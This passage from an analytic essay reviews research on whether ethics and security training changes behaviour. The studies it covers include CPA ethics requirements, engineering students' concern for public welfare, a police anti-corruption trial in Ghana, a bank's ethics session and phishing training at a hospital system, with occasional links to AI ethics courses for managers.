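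American accountants offer a more direct test of teaching ethics to working professionals. A certified public accountant (CPA) must complete about 40 hours of further training a year, including several hours on ethics, and can lose their licence for not completing it. Many states raised the required ethics hours after the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, such as the collapse of the energy company Enron.

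In her doctoral dissertation, *Ethics Continuing Professional Education and the Potential Effect on CPAs' Ethical Behavior*, Carter (2022) examined whether the extra hours of ethics education affected how CPAs behaved. She chose 14 states, home to 46% of the country's CPAs, based on their ethics requirements and whether these changed between 2008 and 2019. She then coded 7,969 sanctions by hand, scoring how serious each accountant's act was and how severely the state board had punished it.

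The sanctions were a poor measure of conduct. State boards differed in how closely they monitored accountants and in how much they published. Carter concludes that the number of sanctions may depend more on a board's oversight and its funding than on how accountants behave. A board that hires two more investigators might sanction 60 accountants in a year instead of 30, even if accountants in that state had become more honest.

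Longer ethics requirements can also raise the number of violations directly, because accountants have more hours to complete and failing to complete them is itself a violation. The adviser study is less open to these problems because it compares advisers in the same office in the same year, who face the same rules and regulators.

### The 150-hour rule

American accountants also need a set amount of university study to qualify. Florida raised the requirement from 120 credit hours to 150 in 1983, in effect adding a fifth year, and every other state had followed by 2015. Because states changed at different times, researchers can compare accountants who qualified in the same year under different rules. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024) made this comparison in *Occupational licensing and minority participation in professional labor markets*, mainly to find out whom the rule kept out of the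 profession, but they also examined the disciplinary records of 388,200 accountants.

They found no significant difference in discipline between accountants who qualified before and after the rule. The table converts their estimates into cases per thousand accountants. The last column gives a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated as two standard errors either side of each estimate.

| Violation | Accountants with one on record, per 1,000 | Estimated change under the rule | Approximate range |
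|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 5.4 | −0.2 | −2.2 to +1.8 |
| Administrative, such as unpaid dues or missed training | 2.8 | +0.6 | −1.1 to +2.3 |
| Tax, such as tax fraud | 0.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 to +0.3 |
| Professional, such as negligent accounts or theft | 1.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 to +0.5 |

Sutherland and colleagues say that any improvement was "at best, rather small", because even the most favourable end of the range is only 2.3% of a standard deviation. But discipline is rare, so the same problem arises as with the advisers. A quarter of the average rate of 5.4 per thousand is about 1.4 per thousand, well inside the range. Their figures imply a higher rate, about 9 per thousand, for accountants who qualified before the rule, most of whom have had longer careers. A quarter of that is about 2.3 per thousand, at the edge of the range. The accountants' records therefore do not rule out an effect proportionally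 as large as the one on advisers.

The estimates for tax and professional violations point to a fairly large fall given how rare these cases are, but they are much too imprecise to rely on. For tax violations, the range includes a fall greater than the average number of cases.

A more basic problem is that the rule had little to do with ethics. The accountants' professional body justified the extra year by pointing to new accounting standards, new tax laws and more complex business methods. Most states then let candidates fill the 30 hours with any courses they liked, including ones like art history that have no bearing on tax fraud.

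*Occupation-Specific Education Requirements and Occupational Silos* (Le and Shah, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, looked at states that required more of the hours to be in accounting. The number of misconduct cases did not change significantly there either. Le and Shah used disciplinary data from Sutherland and colleagues, so their result rests on the same kind of records. It suggests that making the extra study more relevant to the job was not enough to visibly change conduct. But studying more accounting is not the same as studying more ethics, and neither paper tests what a year of professional ethics would do.

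The rule also reduced the number of new accountants by about 14%, and by 26% among Black and Hispanic candidates, a drawback to consider before making AI ethics courses compulsory. Fewer people passed the licensing exam on their first attempt, while more passed after failing. Several states have begun to roll back the requirement.

### Why advisers and accountants differ

Content probably explains most of the difference between the adviser exam and the 150-hour rule. The exam tested candidates on things they would do with clients' money in their new jobs, while the extra year of university could cover any subject.

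The required ethics hours are a harder case because they covered professional conduct and came with a threat to the licence. But an accountant can lose her licence for missing the hours, which gives her a reason to attend but not necessarily to learn, whereas an adviser who hasn't learned the material may fail the exam. Accountants also take the hours throughout their careers, and experienced advisers responded little to ethics coverage. The hours may well have had little effect, but the sanctions in Carter's study are too closely tied to the boards' own efforts to show whether they did.

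The accountants' records are weak evidence that ethics teaching doesn't work. They more strongly suggest that making a requirement long and compulsory isn't enough to make it effective. The adviser result is a better guide, though it comes from one change to one exam.

### What an executive certificate lacks

A certificate in AI ethics may cover some of the same material as the adviser exam, but a manager can usually approve an AI system without one. Advisers must pass their exam before they can start the job, so even reluctant candidates have a strong reason to study. NASAA designs the exam, and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, administers it. Neither depends on candidates' goodwill, whereas a training company that sells certificates to executives may be less willing to fail them.

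After the exam, advisers owe a personal duty to their clients, and their misconduct goes on a public record under their names. If a thief steals money through the insurance company's refund agent, no comparable record will link the loss to the manager who approved the agent. If she moves to another firm, her new employer may never hear about it. Unlike an adviser who has learned to value a clean record, she has no public record to protect, only her reputation among colleagues.

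Voluntary qualifications for financial salespeople are more like the AI ethics training that executives buy. Camarda (2017) compared securities salespeople in Florida and found fewer misconduct disclosures among those with a professional designation, such as Certified Financial Planner. These designations have stricter ethical duties and education requirements than an ordinary sales licence. But salespeople choose to earn them, and those who do may already be less prone to misconduct. Selection could also explain the result if a study found fewer AI incidents at firms whose managers hold an AI ethics certificate.

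The adviser study does not show that ethics teaching works only when a licence is at stake, because everyone who passed either version of the exam needed it for a licence. To find out how much the licence contributes, a researcher would have to compare the same teaching with and without it. A large firm could run a similar test by giving all its managers the same AI ethics course and requiring a randomly chosen half to pass an independent exam before they may approve an AI system. If only the managers who faced the exam became more careful, the firm would know that the course was not enough by itself.

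## Ethics teaching for engineers and scientists

A manager who approves an AI agent relies on engineers to find and report its faults. In the United States, accredited engineering degrees must include some ethics, and the profession's code puts the safety, health and welfare of the public above everything else. If this teaching works, students should finish the degree caring at least as much about the public as when they started.

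In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, sociologist Erin Cech (2014) found that engineering students came to care less about ethics and society over time. She followed 326 students at four American colleges from their first year until 18 months after graduation. A little over half were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the rest were at the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College. She asked them how important professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines were to a successful career. A fourth measure, social consciousness, combined questions about how much students personally cared about improving society, their community, racial understanding and people in need.

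Cech told the US National Society of Professional Engineers in an interview that all four measures fell significantly (NSPE, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare*, 2014). Concern for public welfare did not return among graduates who took engineering jobs, according to a summary of *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*.

### How far the scores fell

An earlier paper from the same project, *Trained to Disengage* (Cech, 2010), reports the average ratings of 245 students who started engineering in 2003 and stayed in it. The students rated each item from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important).

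| Importance to a successful career | First year | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |

The students' rating of professional ethics barely changed and stayed above 4 out of 5. Their interest in how people use technology and how it affects them fell much more. That drop arguably matters more for AI risk, because an engineer can believe in professional duty and still never think to test an AI agent by sending it a hostile email.

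Cech gives an example of this kind of oversight in the NSPE interview. A team of computer scientists was building software to help autistic children recognise facial expressions. When a group of high school students toured the lab, several could not get it to work, and one of them said it failed on Black people. Everyone who worked in the lab was white, and nobody had tested it on anyone with darker skin.

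The falling scores do not prove that engineering school made students care less. Cech had no comparison group of students in other subjects, who might also become less idealistic between 18 and 21. First-year students rated everything above 4.2, so their scores had far more room to fall than to rise. Some of the drop may also come from specialisation, because a student who chooses to work on chemical plants has less reason to study how people use machines.

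### Whether the degree is to blame

Cech blames a "culture of disengagement," in which engineers treat public welfare as a side issue to "real" engineering. She traces it to three beliefs: that engineers can and should keep politics and culture out of technical work, that technical skills are separate from social ones and worth more, and that people succeed or fail on their own merits. A student who holds the last belief may see no reason for engineers to think about poverty.

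If she is right, students on programmes that take ethics seriously should keep more of their concern for the public. Some of her results fit this prediction. For each extra point students gave their programme for emphasising ethical and social issues, they later scored 0.26 to 0.35 points higher on the four measures of concern. The 2010 paper describes the programmes' lack of emphasis on these issues as a cause of the decline.

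That is too strong, because the students themselves rated their programmes' emphasis on ethics, and those who care about ethics may remember more of the teaching on it. Cech also found that students who thought the emphasis had weakened by their third year tended to have higher social consciousness in their fourth. She suggests that these students were resisting the culture around them, but they may have judged their programmes more harshly because they cared more.

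Two other findings count against a simple effect of emphasising ethics on students' views. The four colleges differed in how strongly they stressed ethics and related subjects, yet their students had similar beliefs about public welfare. In the 2010 analysis, students' ratings of their programme predicted changes in their social consciousness but not in their views of professional and ethical responsibilities, which an ethics course might be expected to affect first.

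### Engineers who remember an ethics class

Teaching looks more effective in a later survey of more than 500 working engineers by Cech and Cynthia Finelli, a professor of engineering and education at the University of Michigan. According to The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges*, engineers who had received formal training in ethics and public welfare at school were more likely to understand their responsibility to the public. They were also 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have taken action. About a third of the engineers said they had never received training in public welfare, as students or at work.

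If 23 of every 100 untrained engineers had noticed an issue, for example, the first of these figures implies that about 30 of every 100 trained engineers would have noticed one.

In a nationally representative survey, 46% of engineers had received ethics training at work, but this training did not significantly raise their awareness of their responsibilities. In *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*, Cech and Finelli (2025) conclude that engineers are unlikely to get effective training from employers or professional societies after they graduate.

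Engineers who remembered an ethics class had noticed more problems than other engineers. Finding no difference would have been a bad sign for ethics teaching, but a survey like this can show only a correlation, not that the class caused them to notice more. Students who already cared about the public may have chosen more ethics classes, and colleges that teach ethics well may send their graduates to different employers. An engineer who reported a safety fault last year has a reason to remember a lecture that her colleagues have forgotten. She may also have noticed more problems because her firm has more of them.

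Only the school classes looked effective, which is slight evidence against the idea that conscientious engineers simply remember every kind of training better. If they did, workplace training should have looked effective too. However, students can choose some of their classes, whereas employers often make training compulsory, so selection could still explain the difference.

A better study would record who took the class when it was taught, and follow engineers from before the class until several years into their jobs. Cech's project at the four colleges shows that a researcher can keep in touch with engineers after graduation. Assigning students to the class by lottery would remove most of the selection bias.

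### What makes a science ethics course work

Evaluations of individual courses avoid the problem of memory because researchers test people soon after teaching them. Waples, Antes and their co-authors, who pooled the business ethics courses, also pooled 26 ethics programmes for scientists in a 2009 meta-analysis and found a modest overall effect. Programmes did better if they used cases, active participation and practice in making realistic decisions. Stand-alone seminars also did better than ethics lessons inside existing courses.

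That last result appears to conflict with Cech's proposal that teachers put questions about public welfare into ordinary engineering homework and exams. She argues that students will otherwise learn that public welfare does not matter. Both could be right, since a seminar may teach ethics better in the short run while lessons in technical courses do more to change what students think engineering is. The pooled studies mostly measure short-run learning.

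The size of the effect also depended on the evaluator's field and on what they measured. This is a reason for caution about small differences between teaching methods, which may come from the evaluations rather than the teaching.

Watts and colleagues updated this work in 2017, pooling 66 studies, and found that courses evaluated since 2000 had larger effects than older ones. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online*, a report on an undergraduate workshop in Utah, gives a similar summary of the field: most studies find modest effects at best, though recent reviews suggest that programmes are improving. Teachers may have learned from earlier failures, but evaluators may also have become better at writing tests that match the lessons, which would raise the measured effect even if the teaching had stayed the same.

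A later meta-analysis, *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, casts doubt on some of the older advice. The most effective courses got learners emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Courses that relied mainly on intellectual discussion of ethical problems, often considered the best method, did significantly worse. Waples and colleagues had advised business teachers to include ethical standards. In the meta-analysis, discussing and applying standards helped people gain knowledge, but courses that succeeded on other outcomes tended to leave them out.

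The later meta-analysis also examined several course features together, and some earlier findings disappeared, such as the advantage of teaching people from a single discipline. Examining features together matters because a course with emotional role play is probably also small, voluntary and run by an enthusiast, and comparing one feature at a time attributes the effects of all these features to the role play.

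These results support using an AI ethics course to rehearse an objection to a launch, as in Giving Voice to Values, rather than to discuss fairness in general. However, they are about learning, not conduct.

### Scientists' reports of their own misbehaviour

Melissa Anderson and colleagues looked at conduct more directly in a 2007 paper. They used a national survey that asked scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health about their training in research ethics, their mentors and their own misbehaviour. More than 3,200 scientists at different career stages replied.

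Among early-career scientists, those who had been taught research ethics were more likely to admit to problems with how they handled data. Among mid-career scientists, those who had received both separate ethics training and ethics teaching within other courses misbehaved less in several areas, including cutting corners. Because these associations point in opposite directions, the training itself probably does not explain the whole pattern.

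Young scientists who have just studied the rules may recognise more of their own lapses. An untrained colleague who drops an inconvenient data point may not know that this breaks a rule. Trained scientists may then look worse than they are, as may firms that report more AI incidents after a good course.

Other research on ethics education and misconduct has also produced mixed results, according to *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research*, a study of researchers in the Arab region. It suggests that the results may depend on a course's length, methods and aims, and on whether the people around a scientist support what she has learned.

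Anderson and colleagues' results on mentoring fit that last suggestion. Early-career scientists misbehaved less if their mentors had guided them on ethics and research, but more if their mentors had advised them on money and professional survival. Again, this is a correlation, and scientists in highly competitive fields may both need more advice on survival and behave worse. But a mentor's advice on getting ahead could plausibly undo the effect of an ethics lecture. The insurance manager probably has a mentor too, who may well have told her that people who delay launches do not get promoted.

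### Ethics lessons for computer scientists

Computer science students are the closest group here to the people who build AI systems. Since the academic year 2021/2022, the University of Groningen has offered them a course called Ethical Aspects in Natural Language Processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes the course's six weeks of lectures and practical exercises. In one exercise, students label the emotions in a set of texts and find out how often they disagree about data that an AI system would treat as fact. In some years, students finished the course by teaching high school pupils about language technology.

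The exercises resemble the students' future work and use the kind of active practice that did well in the pooled studies. Nissim and colleagues quote a student for whom the course turned ethics into "a very real and tangible affair". This feedback is encouraging, but it belongs at the first level of Kirkpatrick's scheme, learners' reactions. The paper was written to give other teachers ideas and does not follow graduates into jobs.

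Cech and Finelli went further with a course at the University of Michigan in 2024. Eleven of its 16 students were taking master's degrees in electrical engineering and computer science, and the others were undergraduates. They met for two hours a week over seven weeks. The first part covered engineers' duties to the public, and the second covered what stops engineers from fulfilling them, such as corporate interests and the low status of "social" questions. In the third, the students planned what they would do. They wrote newspaper opinion pieces about a technology that worried them, studied the legal protection for whistleblowers and worked out how they would report several invented cases of wrongdoing.

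Cech and Finelli surveyed the class on the first and last days. By the end, students were significantly more likely to say that they worried about the effects of new technology on Americans' privacy and security. They also agreed more with statements about wanting a career that helps people, but with only 16 students, most of the changes could be due to chance. The survey had no comparison group of students who had not taken the class.

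The course was voluntary, and Cech and Finelli argue that this makes their results conservative, since students who signed up probably cared about public welfare already and had less room to improve. But among the pooled business courses, voluntary ones had about twice the average effect of compulsory ones, which suggests the opposite. A required version might well achieve less with students who resent it. In interviews with more than 60 master's students at a leading American engineering programme, about a third were apathetic about ethics training, and some called it "just a box to check off".

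These two evaluations therefore stop before the students start work, when their employers begin to influence what they do. SEFI, the European society for engineering education, acknowledges that the real test of ethics teaching comes later in students' careers, when they are beyond their teachers' reach. A fairly simple study could improve on the present evidence. A university could ask former students, and applicants who lost a lottery for places on the course, what they did about their last serious concern at work.

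### Noticing a problem and acting on it

The evidence that ethics teaching helps engineers notice problems is much better than the evidence that it helps them act against an employer's wishes.

In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), Cech and Finelli asked 120 working engineers to imagine that they were helping to design a phone camera and found their boss falsifying data. They randomly varied whether the false data concerned toxic materials, the camera's performance on different skin tones, its accessibility to disabled people or sexual harassment in the team. The engineers then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with several statements. Using the same invented cases for everyone avoided the problem that engineers who have faced a real dilemma may remember their training differently.

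The table shows the difference in answers between engineers who remembered each kind of undergraduate training and those who did not, adjusted for background. A negative number means that those who remembered the training agreed less.

| Statement | Training in ethical responsibilities | Training in responsibilities to public welfare | Training in consequences for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is irrelevant to my work | −1.00 | −0.86 | −0.76 |
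| Reporting it would be outside my comfort zone | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| My colleagues might respect me less if I reported it | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

Only the differences in the first row are statistically significant at the 5% level. Engineers who had studied ethical responsibilities were much more likely to see the problem as their concern, but they were hardly more comfortable reporting it. Training in public welfare may have helped more with reporting, though only about 23 people had received it. As in the larger survey, the training was not randomly assigned.

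The kind of problem affected engineers' comfort with reporting it more than any kind of training did. Compared with engineers who read about toxic materials, those who read about false harassment figures scored 0.97 points higher on discomfort about reporting, and those who read about accessibility scored 0.64 points higher. These differences are also more trustworthy than those between kinds of training, because the versions were randomly assigned. A course that covers only obvious physical dangers may therefore leave students unprepared to object to other problems, such as an AI system that fails disabled customers.

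The larger survey points the same way. If both of its percentages compare shares of all the engineers, trained engineers noticed issues 1.30 times as often as untrained ones and acted 1.52 times as often. Then, among those who had noticed an issue, the trained engineers were only about

1.52 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.17

times as likely to act. On this reading, more than half of the difference in action comes from noticing more problems in the first place. That would still be valuable, since nobody can report a fault she has not seen.

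Even the remaining 17% is weak evidence that engineers would defy an employer, because an engineer "takes action" if she mentions a fault to a grateful boss who fixes it. Cech and Finelli cite interviews in which nearly three quarters of engineers had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma, and many described pressure from employers to put productivity and profit first. In a survey they also cite, 7% of engineers said such a dilemma was the main reason they had left a previous job. Like the investment advisers who left firms before a scandal, these engineers acted on their concerns, but leaving may not have helped the people at risk.

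The master's students in the interviews mostly knew about the dangers of AI, including biased algorithms and threats to privacy, but many said they didn't feel equipped to respond to something unethical. One asked the interviewer, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" The Michigan course teaches engineers about hotlines, regulators and whistleblower laws, but Cech and Finelli think better education is probably not enough without reliable ways to report concerns at work and more support for engineers who use them.

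## Training at work: a bank, a police force and a hospital system

Cech and Finelli found no significant benefit from the ethics training that engineers receive from their employers. This is disappointing, because employers should have some advantages over universities in teaching ethics. They know which decisions their staff face, can make everyone attend, and control the targets and promotions that may undo the training's effects. Researchers have studied workplace training more closely among bank employees, traffic police in Ghana and the staff of a Californian hospital system.

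### A bank before and after one session

*Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?* (Warren, Gaspar and Laufer, 2014) surveyed a bank's employees before the bank introduced a single session of ethics training and for up to two years afterwards.

Most of the improvement lasted. At the final survey, employees still reported seeing less unethical behaviour than before the training. They also had stronger intentions to behave ethically and more confidence in how the bank managed ethics. Employees had rated the bank's official values as more important after the training, but this gain had disappeared by the final survey.

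The better behaviour continued after the values had faded, so Warren and colleagues conclude that something else kept it going. Employees may have learned what their colleagues would no longer tolerate, for example, or come to believe that the bank would act on a complaint. Many designers of ethics training assume that it works by teaching people the firm's values, but in that case the better behaviour should have faded too.

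The measure of behaviour is better than most questionnaires because employees described what they had seen others do. People often report more misconduct after training, so a fall in reports is slightly stronger evidence of improvement than it looks. But these are still survey answers, and some offenders may have become more discreet.

A bigger problem is that the bank had no untrained comparison group. Employees could have become more careful over the two years for other reasons, such as a new chief executive, a visit from the regulator or a scandal at a competitor. Staff turnover could have had the same effect if people who disliked the new rules left. The fading of the official values is evidence against the idea that employees had just become more positive about everything, but it can't rule out a real improvement with some other cause.

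The bank could have avoided much of this uncertainty by training half its branches a year before the rest. If misconduct had then fallen first in those branches, the training would have been the obvious explanation.

### Training as legal cover

The word "cosmetic" in the title refers to a long-running complaint that American companies buy ethics training to impress judges and prosecutors. Critics of diversity training make a similar complaint.

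The legal incentive comes from federal rules on sentencing companies and other organisations. Jackson and Grilli, in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, date these rules to November 1991 and count only two comprehensive amendments in the next 26 years. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge works out the fine from a base amount and a "culpability score", which depends partly on whether the organisation had an effective compliance and ethics programme. In both this edition and the Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010), an organisation starts with 5 points, gains more if, for example, senior people took part in the crime, and loses 3 if it had an effective programme.

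Each score has a lowest and a highest multiplier. Suppose that the base fine is $10 million and nothing else changes the score. Without a programme, the firm has 5 points and faces

1 × $10 million to 2 × $10 million, or $10–20 million.

With one, it has 2 points and faces

0.4 × $10 million to 0.8 × $10 million, or $4–8 million.

The programme cuts the fine by 60%, which would pay for a lot of training.

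On paper, training alone cannot earn a firm this discount, because it is only one of several things a programme must include. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2021) also requires the firm to exercise due diligence in preventing and detecting crime and to promote an ethical culture. Critics argue that a lawyer can produce an attendance list more easily than evidence of a culture. A firm that mainly wants the list will look for the cheapest course that generates one. The EU's duty on AI literacy may give firms a similar reason to collect certificates.

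Hardly any convicted firm has received the discount, although the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) describes its approach as "carrot and stick". According to its thirtieth-anniversary review, about 10.4% of the organisations sentenced had a compliance and ethics programme. Only 11 of these, or about one in twenty, got a lower score for it, which is 0.5% of all offenders. Either judges found most of the programmes inadequate or the firms broke some other condition, such as reporting the crime promptly.

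These figures are little help in judging whether programmes prevent crime, because they exclude firms whose programmes worked. They also exclude firms that prosecutors decided not to charge, and American prosecutors also consider compliance programmes when making that decision. The 11 discounts therefore probably understate the incentive to have a programme.

A firm can also benefit from training that it buys for a cynical reason. The bank's employees reported better behaviour whatever its lawyers intended. The motive matters more for the kind of training a firm chooses. In the earlier evidence, which is thin, business ethics teaching aimed at compliance had little effect.

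### Two days with Ghana's traffic police

Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2025), in *Proud to Belong*, count the bank study among several that suggest a benefit from ethics training but cannot establish that the training caused it. Their own study is a randomised trial in Ghana, where police misconduct was common. About 60% of Ghanaians think most or all police officers are corrupt, and traffic officers are well known for taking small bribes from drivers.

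The trial covered about 600 traffic officers in 32 police districts in and around the capital, Accra. Harris and colleagues randomly chose 21 districts for the training and kept 11 as controls. They randomised districts rather than individuals because officers work in small teams, where a trained officer might influence an untrained one. Only about half of the officers in the chosen districts attended, because the rest were on duty.

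A former Brazilian police inspector taught the training over two full days, a week apart, in April and May 2019. On the first day, officers discussed why they had joined the police, what an ideal officer would be like and how far the average one fell short. They also worked through cases. In one, an officer is about to search a car for drugs when the driver, an influential man, rings the officer's supervisor, who says to let him go.

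The second day was about changing the police together. Officers watched a documentary about a Brazilian force that had reduced corruption, wrote down a personal goal to carry in their wallets, and made up a group dance inspired by the Māori haka. They left with a new shared identity as "Agents of Change". The inspector sent monthly reminders to WhatsApp groups for six months, and in December the police gave trained officers a certificate and a lapel pin at a ceremony.

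#### Attitudes and honesty after 20 months

Harris and colleagues interviewed 412 officers by phone in December 2020, 20 months after the training. Officers in the chosen districts scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on an index of professional values and 0.16 higher on an index of attitudes towards citizens. The estimates for those who attended are about twice as large, at 0.32 and 0.34. Chance remained a plausible explanation for all four estimates after Harris and colleagues corrected for testing five indexes.

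The other three indexes did not reliably improve. They covered reporting misconduct, supervising junior officers and perceptions of corruption in the force. The first two are the trial's closest measures of what a firm would want its managers to do about AI risk, which is to report problems and check other people's work.

At the end of the call, each officer tossed a coin four times in private and told the interviewer how many tails came up. Each tail earned 10 Ghanaian cedis, a little less than an hour's pay. No one could tell whether a particular officer was lying, but four tosses produce three tails a quarter of the time and four tails one time in sixteen. If a group reported these results much more often than that, some of its officers lied.

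| What officers reported | Expected if all were honest | Control districts | Change in chosen districts | Estimated change for those who attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three tails | 25% | 46% | −8 points | −17 points |
| Three or four tails | 31% | 61% | −11 points | −23 points |
| Average number of tails | 2.0 | 2.55 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

The last column adjusts for attendance. If half of a district's officers attended and the other half were unaffected, an average change of 8 points across the district means a change of about 8 ÷ ½ = 16 points among those who attended. The published estimate is 17 because slightly fewer than half attended.

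On the measure in the second row, training removed roughly three quarters of the excess of high reports (23 points out of 30). On the measure in the third, it removed less than a third of the excess tails, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The result for exactly three tails has the strongest statistical support of these, but Harris and colleagues could not have chosen it in advance, because they had planned a dice game and switched to coins when the pandemic forced them to use the phone. The training probably did make officers more honest in the game, but it is hard to say by how much.

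The result is still remarkable for a two-day course. The accounting students who had studied ethics were more honest only when classmates could see their reports, but these officers were alone on the phone with a stranger who never mentioned the training. Perhaps the officers' new identity affected them more deeply than an ethics programme affects a student. The sums were also small, at most 40 cedis, and an officer who turns down bribes may give up more than that every day.

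#### What happened on the road

Harris and colleagues had planned to find out whether officers behaved better at work by surveying minibus drivers and sending observers to ride with them. The pandemic prevented this too, so they instead obtained police records of how many traffic cases each district filed and sent to court, how many drivers the courts convicted and how much those drivers paid in fines.

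In Ghana, every traffic offence that an officer pursues goes to court, but drivers can avoid this by bribing the officer. More court cases could therefore mean that officers were taking fewer bribes, or that they were working harder, which would be welcome but would not show that they were more honest. The number of cases rises when policing improves, just as reported AI incidents rise after a good course.

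In the three months after the training, the chosen districts filed about 0.26 more cases per officer each month than they otherwise would have. The control districts had filed 0.19 before the training, so this more than doubled the rate. A district with 20 officers would file about nine cases a month instead of four. Convictions also rose, and fines stayed higher for about six months. After that the difference disappeared, and over the whole period after the training, it had no significant effect on any of the four measures.

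These records are the weakest part of the trial. Many of them combined chosen and control districts, or included districts outside the study, so Harris and colleagues could use data from only 17 of the 32 districts. Only four of those were control districts, so one energetic or lazy new commander there could noticeably change the comparison. The records also cover whole districts, where half of the officers had no training. That makes an effect harder to find, so the early jump either reflects a large change among trained officers or is partly luck. After correction for the small number of districts, the early increases are only marginally significant.

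The pandemic does not explain the fading, at least not at first. Cases had already fallen back by the autumn of 2019.

#### Three explanations for the fading

Harris and colleagues suggest that officers who tried to behave differently may have met resistance from peers or superiors and given up. Junior officers had responded most to the training and were also the easiest to punish. Between the first and last surveys, every junior officer in the control districts was promoted, while those in the districts chosen for training were about 12 percentage points less likely to be promoted.

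This result is weak evidence that superiors were holding back honest officers, though it would be the most important in the trial if they were. It rests on few people, since about a third of all the officers were junior and the gap probably comes to around 11 officers in the chosen districts. The officers reported their own ranks, and those reports look unreliable because 19% of all officers appear to have been demoted in about two years. The data also don't connect missed promotions to honest acts, and a superior might have passed over an officer for many other reasons.

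A second explanation is that officers needed reminding. Cases rose while the WhatsApp groups were busiest, and again in February and March 2020, soon after the award ceremony. Harris and colleagues chose not to read the chats so that officers could talk freely, which means they cannot check how closely activity in the groups matched activity on the road. But reminders are cheap, and the timing suggests they may help, so they are worth trying.

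The third and most encouraging possibility is that drivers responded to the stricter enforcement by breaking fewer rules or offering fewer bribes, in control districts as well as chosen ones. Harris and colleagues consider this less likely because enforcement remained low. Even when enforcement peaked, the average officer in the chosen districts filed only about one case every two months, which few drivers would have noticed.

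The first two explanations can both be true. An officer who hears from fellow trainees every week may find it easier to put up with a hostile boss. Harris and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ukrainian law students took integrity training and then had a chance to help with bribes. The training worked only if they knew most of their peers had taken it too. The Ghanaian evidence on this point is mixed, since trained officers did no better in districts with more trained colleagues.

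Ghana doubled its police salaries in 2010, and researchers who rode with truck drivers found that bribery then went up. The raise did not remove the reward for taking a bribe, just as a higher salary for the insurance manager would not remove her bonus for clearing the backlog.

### Fake emails at a hospital system

Phishing is the use of deceptive emails to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers now send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This training is about security, not ethics, but it resembles the AI training that firms give their staff. It covers a technical risk, the employer imposes it, and it aims to make busy people stop and check. It is also easier to study because software records every click.

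*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, from doctors and nurses to office staff. The hospital system randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In one group, employees who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four, they saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and the lesson was either general or about the email they had just clicked on.

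Employees in the four training groups clicked less often than the control group, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. Ho and colleagues also report this as a 9.5% lower likelihood of clicking, after adjusting for differences between the emails. The control group's average click rate across the ten emails was about 14%. At these rates, about 1,400 of 10,000 untrained people would click on a typical email, compared with about 1,230 of 10,000 people in a training group, and a single click may be all an attacker needs.

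On the scale used for ethics courses, this is an effect of

0.017 ÷ √(0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 0.05 standard deviations,

about a third of the effect of the meat-ethics class on lunches. With so many employees, Ho and colleagues could still be confident that the effect was real.

The email's content affected clicks far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a request to reset an email password, but 31% clicked on an announcement about holiday entitlement, and the trained groups did no better than the control group on the holiday email. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. Similarly, learning to test for hidden instructions in emails may leave the insurance manager no better prepared for a risk that looks like routine business.

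#### Ten seconds of training

The lessons had little chance to work because most employees barely looked at them. More than half of all visits ended within ten seconds. Employees finished 24% of the lessons, and the rate was the same for people who had seen one before, so they had not simply tired of the exercise. Volunteers in some earlier laboratory experiments, which produced much better results, spent as long as 15 minutes on the material.

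Employees also saw a lesson only if they clicked. By the end of the trial, a little over 40% of those in the training groups had never seen one, and the 1.7-point average includes them. The effect on people who had the training must have been larger than the average, as with the Ghanaian officers who were on duty.

Employees who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who saw one and did not finish. This may be selection, since conscientious people are more likely to finish. But people who finished the pages of plain advice did no better than those who didn't, and selection alone should have made them look better too. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something. Employees who completed several of the plain pages became more likely to click, although they had to fail several times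 to be shown that many.

The staff also took a compulsory online security course every year. It had no control group, so Ho and colleagues compared employees who had taken it recently with those who had taken it many months before. They found no sign that recent trainees clicked less, which is evidence against a benefit that wears off and needs renewing each year. The comparison could not detect a permanent benefit, because employees would then do equally well however long ago they took the course. But a permanent benefit seems unlikely given how often people clicked.

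Other trials of phishing training have also had poor results. In an earlier trial with 14,000 employees of a large organisation, those who received the lessons were more likely to be fooled afterwards than those who did not. The same research group later found a small benefit, but employees did just as well with only an email warning of consequences for future failures. The training may help mainly by reminding employees that phishing exists.

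Ho and colleagues conclude that a hospital with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on technical protection, such as a password manager that won't fill in a password on the wrong website. The insurance company could similarly configure its payment system so that no AI agent can pay a refund until someone has filed test results. The manager would then not need to remember her course, though someone at the firm would have to know enough to design the rule.

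### What the cases have in common

| | Bank | Ghana's traffic police | Hospital system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | One session | Two full days, then messages and a ceremony | A short lesson after each click |
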